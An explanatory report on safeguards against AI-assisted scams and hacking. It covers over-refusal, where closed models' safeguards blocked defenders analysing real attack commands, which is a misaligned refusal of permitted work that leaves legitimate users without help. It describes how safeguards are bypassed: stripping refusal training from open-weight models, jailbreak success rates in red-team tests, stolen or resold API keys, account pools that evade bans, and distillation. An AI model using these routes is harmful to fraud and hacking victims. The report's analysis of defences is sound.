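A bank can check things that an AI developer can't. When Maria pays the invoice, her bank may be able to compare the name on the new account with her builder's and see that the account opened last week. It can then delay the payment or ring her. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked a link in the trial with older volunteers said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

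A single story doesn't show how often banks succeed, but there is some larger-scale evidence that stepping in before victims pay more can work. The FBI says its Operation Level Up, which targets cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. The FBI's estimate depends on a guess about what people would otherwise have lost. It is also small next to the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to these scams in 2025 alone.

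Cryptocurrency limits what banks can do. Complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses. A bank may see only that a customer is moving money to an account in their own name at a cryptocurrency exchange, which is legal and common. The customer pays the scammer later, outside the bank.

Phone networks can block known scam numbers and verify caller ID. But *Guarding Conversations* (2026) says both methods struggle when callers fake their numbers, and neither can assess what the caller says. The paper presents an iPhone assistant that transcribes a call, looks for signs of a scam and warns the user during the call. Unlike an AI developer's filter, it works the same way whether the caller is a person or a machine, and whichever model the scammer uses. But the user must be willing to let software listen to their calls.

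Social media and messaging platforms can see how scammers find their victims. OpenAI thinks the way a scam reaches people plays a significant role in its success, however much AI the scammers use. Social media adverts seem to have been a key part of the fake dating agency's success, so a platform could have stopped much of the scam at the start by rejecting them. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they moved promising targets to encrypted apps, where the first platform's safeguards can't reach the conversation. This is some evidence that platforms do catch scammers.

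App store reviews fail too. The Chinese studio produced more than 20 dating apps designed to get past Apple's and Google's reviews. Reviewers who examine one app at a time have much the same problem as a classifier that reads one message at a time.

AI developers still have good reason to improve their own safeguards. A model should refuse when someone openly asks for help defrauding pensioners, and in the 2025 tests several didn't. Developers can also pass on what they learn, as Anthropic did when it gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps. But for a message like the one to Maria, better training can't enable a model to find out whose account it is, and her bank has a much better chance of doing so.

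## Can attackers switch to models without safeguards?

Criminals can already switch to models without working safeguards, and for most scams and ordinary hacking they lose little by switching. Thousands of open-weight models with their refusals removed are free to download. The newest hacking skills are harder to get. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, so the safeguards on the leading models mainly delay criminals' access to those skills.

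### Why a downloaded model is hard to guard

Every request to Fable 5 passes through Anthropic's computers, where classifiers can block it and staff can review the logs. An open-weight model is a set of files, and whoever runs it decides what other software to run alongside it. Its developer can publish a classifier with it, but a criminal has no reason to run the classifier.

An open-weight model's refusal training comes with the download because it is part of the model's parameters, but users can change those parameters. UK AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the parameters. In 2024, the researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that refusal depends on only a small part of a model's internal workings, which may be one reason the training is often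 easy to reverse.

Most criminals wouldn't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October the site took down a version of one model that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions. Takedowns also don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

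Attackers who have downloaded an open-weight model can also avoid later fixes to its safeguards. After Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and from 1 July it covered everyone who used the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do this for the version it hosts and can publish a safer version for download, but it can't make attackers stop using the old one.

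The Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, ran into these limits with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking in Epoch AI's October comparison. When Z.ai launched the model in August, it planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the downloaded files. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. After that, Z.ai could not remove any fault the partners had missed from the copies people had downloaded.

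### How open-weight models respond to hacking requests

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which the company Scale AI sent 1,849 hacking-related prompts to six models. People wrote the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

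The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI labs, companies and governments, so it benefits if customers worry about the results. The AI judge may also have made mistakes. With this many prompts, though, chance would move the 44% by only two or three percentage points either way, much too little to explain the gap between the open and closed models.

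The 44% figure probably understates the help a determined attacker could get. The test didn't include follow-up requests, and an attacker could download a version that no longer refuses.

Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 were worse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

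Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to make open-weight models look dangerous, but government testers found much the same in other Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a network. According to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

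A model that agrees to help may still lack the skill to succeed. In July, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. However, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78% for Claude Mythos 5.

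Anthropic's tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 was a large step up. It wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and shared it only with selected defenders. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test.

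### How many months behind?

In the latest estimates, open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability and six to seven months behind in hacking. Both estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score. It published the general estimate in May, based on models released since January 2026. The hacking estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, dates from 16 October and includes GLM-5.3.

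The UK AI Security Institute's often-quoted estimate of a four-to-eight-month lag comes from its 2025 trends report, covers general ability rather than hacking, and relies on outside data. When the institute measured hacking in July 2026, it found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research put the hacking lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

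These figures depend heavily on the test. On the institute's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Besides technical skill, a long attack requires planning and persistence, and open-weight models may lag further behind in those.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on a test they have seen, so the private results are probably more accurate.

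Open models may not always lag further behind in hacking than in other skills. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Its general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026.

If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a model with the skills that OpenAI rated "Critical" in Astra on 1 September would be free to download around March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation. UK AISI warned in July that its own estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by closed ones.

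Open-weight models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### Resold accounts and copied models

Attackers can also buy access to a closed model from someone else. The National Cyber Security Centre has reported attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models, and the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys. These attackers still send their requests through the developer's computers, so refusal training and classifiers still apply. The main advantage for attackers is avoiding consequences for their own accounts. If the developer closes one account, a reseller can supply another, and the developer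 may never learn who the buyer was. Resale would be more dangerous if the account had vetted access, because developers lift some safeguards for those accounts.

Attackers may not need a closed model if someone else has illicitly distilled it, which means using its answers to train a copy. If that person publishes the copy's weights, the original developer's classifiers and account bans don't apply to it.

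Nobody has shown publicly how much of the Chinese models' progress came from copying. According to Axios, some researchers think Z.ai may have made GLM-5.2 this way, by copying the closed models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation, that Z.ai is very good at building models and has worked on this series longer than almost anyone else in the industry. Both explanations could be partly true.

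Distillation may be less useful for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at writing exploits. A distilled model can learn only from the original model's answers, and hacking classifiers withhold many of the useful ones. If that is the reason, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open ones. They would not help if someone stole a closed model's parameters, because the thief would have the whole model.

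### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should make the most of the adaptation buffer instead of trying to stop dangerous skills from ever spreading. She points out that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of skill gets rapidly cheaper. A government could perhaps keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but to keep a fixed skill out of criminals' hands indefinitely, it would have to monitor more and more people and computers, with less and less success.

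Toner would therefore use the months before a skill spreads to strengthen society's defences. For hacking, she suggests helping critical infrastructure providers rework their security, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

Suppose open-weight models trail by six months, and a class of organisations, such as regional hospitals, needs nine months to patch its systems. If both clocks start when a closed model first has the dangerous skill, the hospitals are exposed for three months. In general, if *L* is the lag, *W* is how many months before that model defenders learn of the danger, and *P* is the time they need to prepare, then

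exposure = *P* − (*L* + *W*)

or zero if the result is negative. The buffer is *L* + *W*. If defenders learn of the danger only after the closed model exists, *W* is negative.

| Situation | Lag (*L*) | Warning (*W*) | Preparation (*P*) | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Forecasters see the skill coming two months early | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Defenders hear about it two months late | 6 | −2 | 9 | 5 |
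| Open-weight models catch up faster | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Hospitals patch faster | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The lag grows if developers of open-weight models delay publishing the weights, or if closed developers prevent their models from being copied or stolen. It shrinks when someone finds a better way to train existing models. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by training GLM-5.2 further, scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

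The warning time depends on forecasting and on how soon developers tell defenders what their models can do. Anthropic gave defenders some warning when it announced Mythos Preview and shared it through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But they also say that models with similar skills "have now arrived", less than six months after the announcement.

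Preparation time has been harder to shorten. AI can find a flaw and write the fix quickly, but it protects nobody until people install it. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer who writes as jyn considers getting fixes installed the hard part that remains. A hospital may have to test an update against its medical equipment, wait for a supplier, or find a safe time to switch a system off. Automatic updates and replacing old equipment would help, but many organisations can't do either quickly.

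The example also leaves out the danger that fixes themselves create. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can now work backwards from it to an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows. These tests used a restricted model, but in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

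If an attacker can build an exploit within days of a fix appearing, hospitals that take nine months to install the fix are exposed for almost all of that time. Finding 10,000 flaws early therefore brings risks as well as benefits for organisations that patch slowly.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers could also try to build open-weight models that never learned the dangerous material. Removing such a model's refusals would not give a criminal that knowledge, because someone would have to teach it to the model first.

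In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) estimates that choosing the training data carefully makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering. But Casper also says that current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or perhaps a couple of hundred. In each step, the computer adjusts the model's parameters after processing a small batch of examples. Even if careful data selection raised a limit of a couple of hundred steps tenfold, an attacker would need only a few thousand, which is very little compared with training a large model from scratch.

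Filtering training data also works poorly against hacking. A developer can remove papers on making a biological virus more dangerous and still have a good general-purpose model, but removing everything that would help a hacker would also remove much of what programmers need to write secure code. A filtered model might also find the missing material online if a user connected it to the web. For scams, there is almost nothing to remove, because a model that can write a friendly message can also write a fraudulent one.

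Some developers add security-related training data rather than filter it out. Z.ai added data and exercises that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws because it wanted the model to help defenders. The model's skill at exploiting flaws rose even more than the company had intended.

### The argument over open release

Defenders sometimes need a model that will handle malicious code without refusing. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the real attack commands they had to send (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. A closed model with fewer restrictions would have avoided the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have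 had to send that data to another company.

After the incident, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to develop open-source security tools, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Many of the same companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google joined later. Nvidia has a financial interest in these models because it sells the chips that run them. Z.ai argues on fairness grounds that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools.

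Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, the attackers will probably benefit first.

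Public evidence of harm is limited so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But six weeks is a short time for investigators to trace an attack to a particular model, especially when the developer has no logs of its use. British officials have since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, some using cheap open-weight models, although that doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was involved.

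A restriction on closed models that lasts six months is worth having if the aim is to give hospitals time to patch. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made it pointless to debate such restrictions. That would be right if the aim were to keep hacking skills from criminals permanently.

A temporary delay before publishing weights would fit that aim better than a permanent ban. In the hospital example, an extra three months would close the gap, and vetted defenders could use the model in the meantime, as Z.ai's partners did in August. But every developer with a sufficiently capable model would have to wait, in China as well as in the United States, because criminals need only one of them to publish.

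Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not support a ban either. He wants governments to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking skills reportedly covers only certain closed models so far. It leaves out open models, for which testing before release matters most, because a developer can still add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after release.

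## Can monitoring, repairs and vetted access make up for what filters miss?

Monitoring, repairs and vetted access make up for some of what filters miss, but they work much better against long-running misuse than against quick attacks. A fraud network that chats with thousands of people for weeks leaves investigators a lot of evidence, while an attacker who needs a model's help for one afternoon may finish before anyone looks.

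### Looking for misuse after release

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from automated detection, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They review the activity to work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and sometimes warn governments and other companies.

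Automated detection depends on linking requests that look harmless on their own. The link may be in the text, as when one account sends hundreds of slight variations of a refused request, or in metadata, such as where the traffic comes from. Anthropic uses metadata to find networks of fake accounts, then tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network. If it suspects that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

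Several people can use the same account, though. Anthropic found one that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor looking for patterns in that account could mistake several people's work for one project, or overlook a harmful project among the harmless ones.

Developers also need outside help because they see only part of an operation. Anthropic can see someone writing propaganda with its model but can't see what happens after publication, which is when a social media company first sees it. AI developers and messaging platforms also see different parts of a scam, which is why a lead from WhatsApp could start OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network.

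### Customers whose data is not kept

Many businesses that handle confidential information want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer discards each request after processing it. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't compare it with earlier ones, so misuse spread over several days or accounts is much harder to detect.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos models was meant to remove this blind spot. It mainly affected businesses with zero retention, since the company already kept individual subscribers' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

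Many regulated companies still found the rule hard to accept. On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public beta followed in November.

Under this system, the customer keeps its conversations in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems check recent traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop hacking tools and signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own records.

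This allows monitoring across requests again, but the customer now has to act on the alerts. That could work well for stolen credentials, because a bank can ask an employee whether she made the suspicious requests. It works badly if nobody reads the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now provide the staff to review them. If the customer were a front for criminals, an alert would only warn them. That should be rare, since Anthropic offers the system only to organisations it considers eligible.

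Anthropic may also learn less from the attacks it detects. According to Pogorelec, the company's staff can't review the conversations, and the data isn't used to train classifiers. If an attacker used a new jailbreak through a bank's account, the bank might stop the attack without Anthropic finding out how it worked. Other customers would then stay exposed unless the bank shared the details.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different arrangement, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing in August. The system also looks for patterns across a customer's requests, but it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the conversations. OpenAI can therefore respond even if the customer doesn't, but customers have to accept that OpenAI will learn something about how their staff use the model.

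Anthropic's change also reopened the blind spot for a while. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, but also said that effective detection requires keeping data for a meaningful period. These customers are unlikely to be criminals, but criminals often use keys stolen from legitimate customers.

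### What takedown reports prove

A takedown report is good evidence that a developer caught someone and that its other safeguards had let some misuse through. It can't show what share of misuse the developer catches, because that share is

caught / (caught + missed)

and nobody knows the number missed. A developer that caught 100 operations and missed 10 would have a detection rate of 91%. If it had missed 900, the rate would be 10%, and it could publish exactly the same report.

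Ban counts don't show how well monitoring works. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, later 2025 update) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The rise could reflect more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts per offender. The totals also aren't broken down by reason, so they don't show how many bans involved hacking or fraud.

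One offender can account for thousands of bans without being stopped. Anthropic says operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned the pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second one.

Appeals are a poor measure of how many bans were mistakes. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. Most banned users never appealed, and some honest ones may have switched to another company's model instead.

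Even a detailed study of banned accounts is hard to interpret. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the 832 accounts banned for hacking-related violations by how much risk they posed. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers were moving to riskier work, such as operating inside a victim's network, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

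Better detection alone could produce a rise that large. Suppose 100 dangerous users and 100 minor ones misuse a model in each half of the year. If the developer catches 25 of the dangerous users and 50 of the minor ones in the first half, a third of those it catches are dangerous. If its detection then improves and it catches 64 dangerous users and 50 minor ones in the second half, the share rises to 56%, although the mix of users hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have over-represented some kinds of attacker.

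A developer could estimate its detection rate by paying testers to misuse the model from ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team. It could also check how many of the accounts reported by outsiders it had already flagged. If other companies and the police independently identified 20 criminal accounts, and the developer had already flagged 12 of them, its detection rate for that kind of account would be about 60%. Both estimates would probably be too high, because the most careful criminals are hard for anyone to find.

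The September report describes at least one operation, a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, that Anthropic identified only after researchers at INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project alerted it. But the report also gives evidence that monitoring can work early, as Anthropic shut down several propaganda networks before they had built an audience.

It also describes criminals and rival developers moving to easier targets. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards made its attempts less effective, according to Anthropic. Its employees then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked for Fable, but they did less to protect the industry as a whole.

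### How long misuse lasts before a ban

The most useful figure would be the time from an account's first misuse to its ban, but the published cases give only parts of it. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. These figures don't show when Anthropic first noticed the misuse or how quickly it then acted.

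Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation against roughly 30 targets. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as investigators identified them. The attackers had been active for an unknown length of time before the company detected them.

These cases suggest that serious misuse can continue for weeks. A ban that comes so late can't protect the first victim of an attacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, though it may protect the next one. But developers write up their most notable cases, which would rarely include an attacker they banned within an hour, so the typical delay could be much shorter.

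### Finding and repairing weaknesses

Developers learn about jailbreaks from paid testers, bug bounties and their own monitoring. Someone then has to reproduce the jailbreak, judge how serious it is and decide what to do first. Banning the accounts using it might be a quick response, but a more lasting repair might require retraining a classifier on new examples, then testing that it doesn't block too many legitimate requests.

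OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for Astra. It also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds, because a change that fixes one weakness can reopen another. The company is working with others on a common rating for jailbreaks, and Anthropic has invited other developers to adopt the scale it published in July. A June executive order could help such a scale become a government-recognised practice, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

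A common rating would help most when repairs are slow, because a team that can't fix everything at once needs to know which reported bypass could do the most harm. Anthropic took several weeks to revise its biology classifier, and it announced its June repair to Fable 5 at least 18 days after learning of the bypass.

Bounties give people a reason to report a weakness instead of selling it, but they can't stop someone from doing both. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Those payments were for ordinary security flaws, but someone who finds a jailbreak could also collect a bounty and still sell or use it.

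Developers also use the misuse they catch to repair their safeguards. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes to cover the behaviour it associated with the riskiest users. After the propaganda case, it built automated detection for operations that behave the same way. These changes make a successful method harder to reuse, although an attacker who notices them can try another.

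### What the law requires developers to report

Most misuse of AI for hacking and fraud falls outside the incident-reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

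The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- access to, changes to or theft of a model's parameters without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

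Misuse would usually have to qualify under the first, and the threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack or theft, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude a billion-dollar theft in which a gang directed the model, even though it could cover a similar theft by an unsupervised agent.

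The hacktivist's campaign and the network of dating apps would almost certainly not count, and neither would a universal jailbreak that nobody had used to cause harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Lawmakers amended the act to follow California's law closely, so ordinary fraud and hacking probably fall outside it too.

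The public therefore depends mostly on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic describe scam networks they have caught, but a competitor that quietly banned an identical network would probably not have to report it under either law. Anthropic's promise to the US government in June to report malicious activity may cover much more, but other developers didn't make that promise.

### Who gets fewer restrictions

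Vetted access can help where a classifier can't tell a security tester from a criminal, because the developer has already checked who is asking.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access:

| Access | Intended work |
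|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards | Writing secure code, reviewing it and fixing flaws |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Confirming flaws, analysing malware and checking that fixes work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks on a client's systems, including developing exploits |

The programme is now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new model for approved users. Blue is meant mainly for companies defending their own systems. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says Red requires separate approval and makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

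Both individuals and companies can apply. OpenAI checks individuals' identity and account security, including whether they use hardware security keys, small devices that the owner needs to log in. For companies, OpenAI may check the whole organisation instead. In either case, users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have permission to test.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for dual-use work, called the Cyber Verification Program. Project Glasswing, whose partners get the Mythos models, is more selective.

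Public figures on participation in vetted access programmes are patchy. Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) says OpenAI expanded its programme in April to reach thousands of vetted defenders, which sounds more like a goal than a count. The figures reported for Mythos in June add up to about 160 organisations.

A larger programme helps more defenders but gives criminals more accounts to steal. Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. With 160 accounts, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 15%. With 5,000, it is over 99%, and the developer should expect about five thefts. Glasswing has more users than organisations, since many people may have access at each one.

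Criminals are already trying to get access to restricted AI models. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days in search of an unreleased Claude model. The attacker failed to reach the model but stole ordinary API keys from a company that used Claude. Anthropic says other groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes and the companies that evaluate models.

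Hardware keys protect logins, but many attackers in Anthropic's report stole API keys and session tokens, which may let software use an account without logging in again. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring users after vetting them. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may limit some of the model's abilities for customers with zero data retention because it can't see how those customers use them.

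Developers also can't use vetting to predict what an approved person will do next. If the attacker who claimed to have collected bounties from extortion victims was telling the truth, they would have had a record of legitimate security work. An identity check would confirm that this person existed, and the payments might even have helped their application for access.

### The cost to defenders

Security staff complain that safeguards slow them down while criminals use models that refuse nothing. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, makes this case. When a model won't explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly while the attacker is still inside the network. Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model after the July attack. Most companies couldn't have switched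 so quickly because their business isn't running such models.

Bianco also argues that, a few months earlier, the leading closed models were so much better than open-weight ones that defenders had good reason to tolerate their refusals. He says open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest closed models have stricter safeguards. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready, but gives no refusal rates.

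The complaint about delays is convincing, but the claim that attackers face no penalty goes too far. If unrestricted models were just as useful, the attacker who went after 30 AI companies would have had much less reason to want an unreleased Claude, and the criminals who stole keys could have avoided the trouble. Those thieves may have wanted free computing or someone else's name on their activity, but their effort suggests that the leading closed models still offer something attackers value.

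OpenAI accepts part of the complaint. Before releasing Astra, it said the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

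These programmes are reasonable for a security company that applies in advance, but they do much less for a small hospital that has never heard of Daybreak and finds malware on a Saturday night. Keeping logs in the customer's own cloud doesn't help with refusals either. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, praised Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for keeping sensitive data under the customer's control, but Anthropic says the system doesn't change how the model behaves.

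The 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found are some evidence of what defenders gain from vetted access. But this figure counts flaws found rather than fixes installed, and the partners might have found some of the same flaws with a public or open-weight model. A better test would compare how quickly similar security teams fix serious flaws with and without vetted access, and how often refusals delay them during a real attack.
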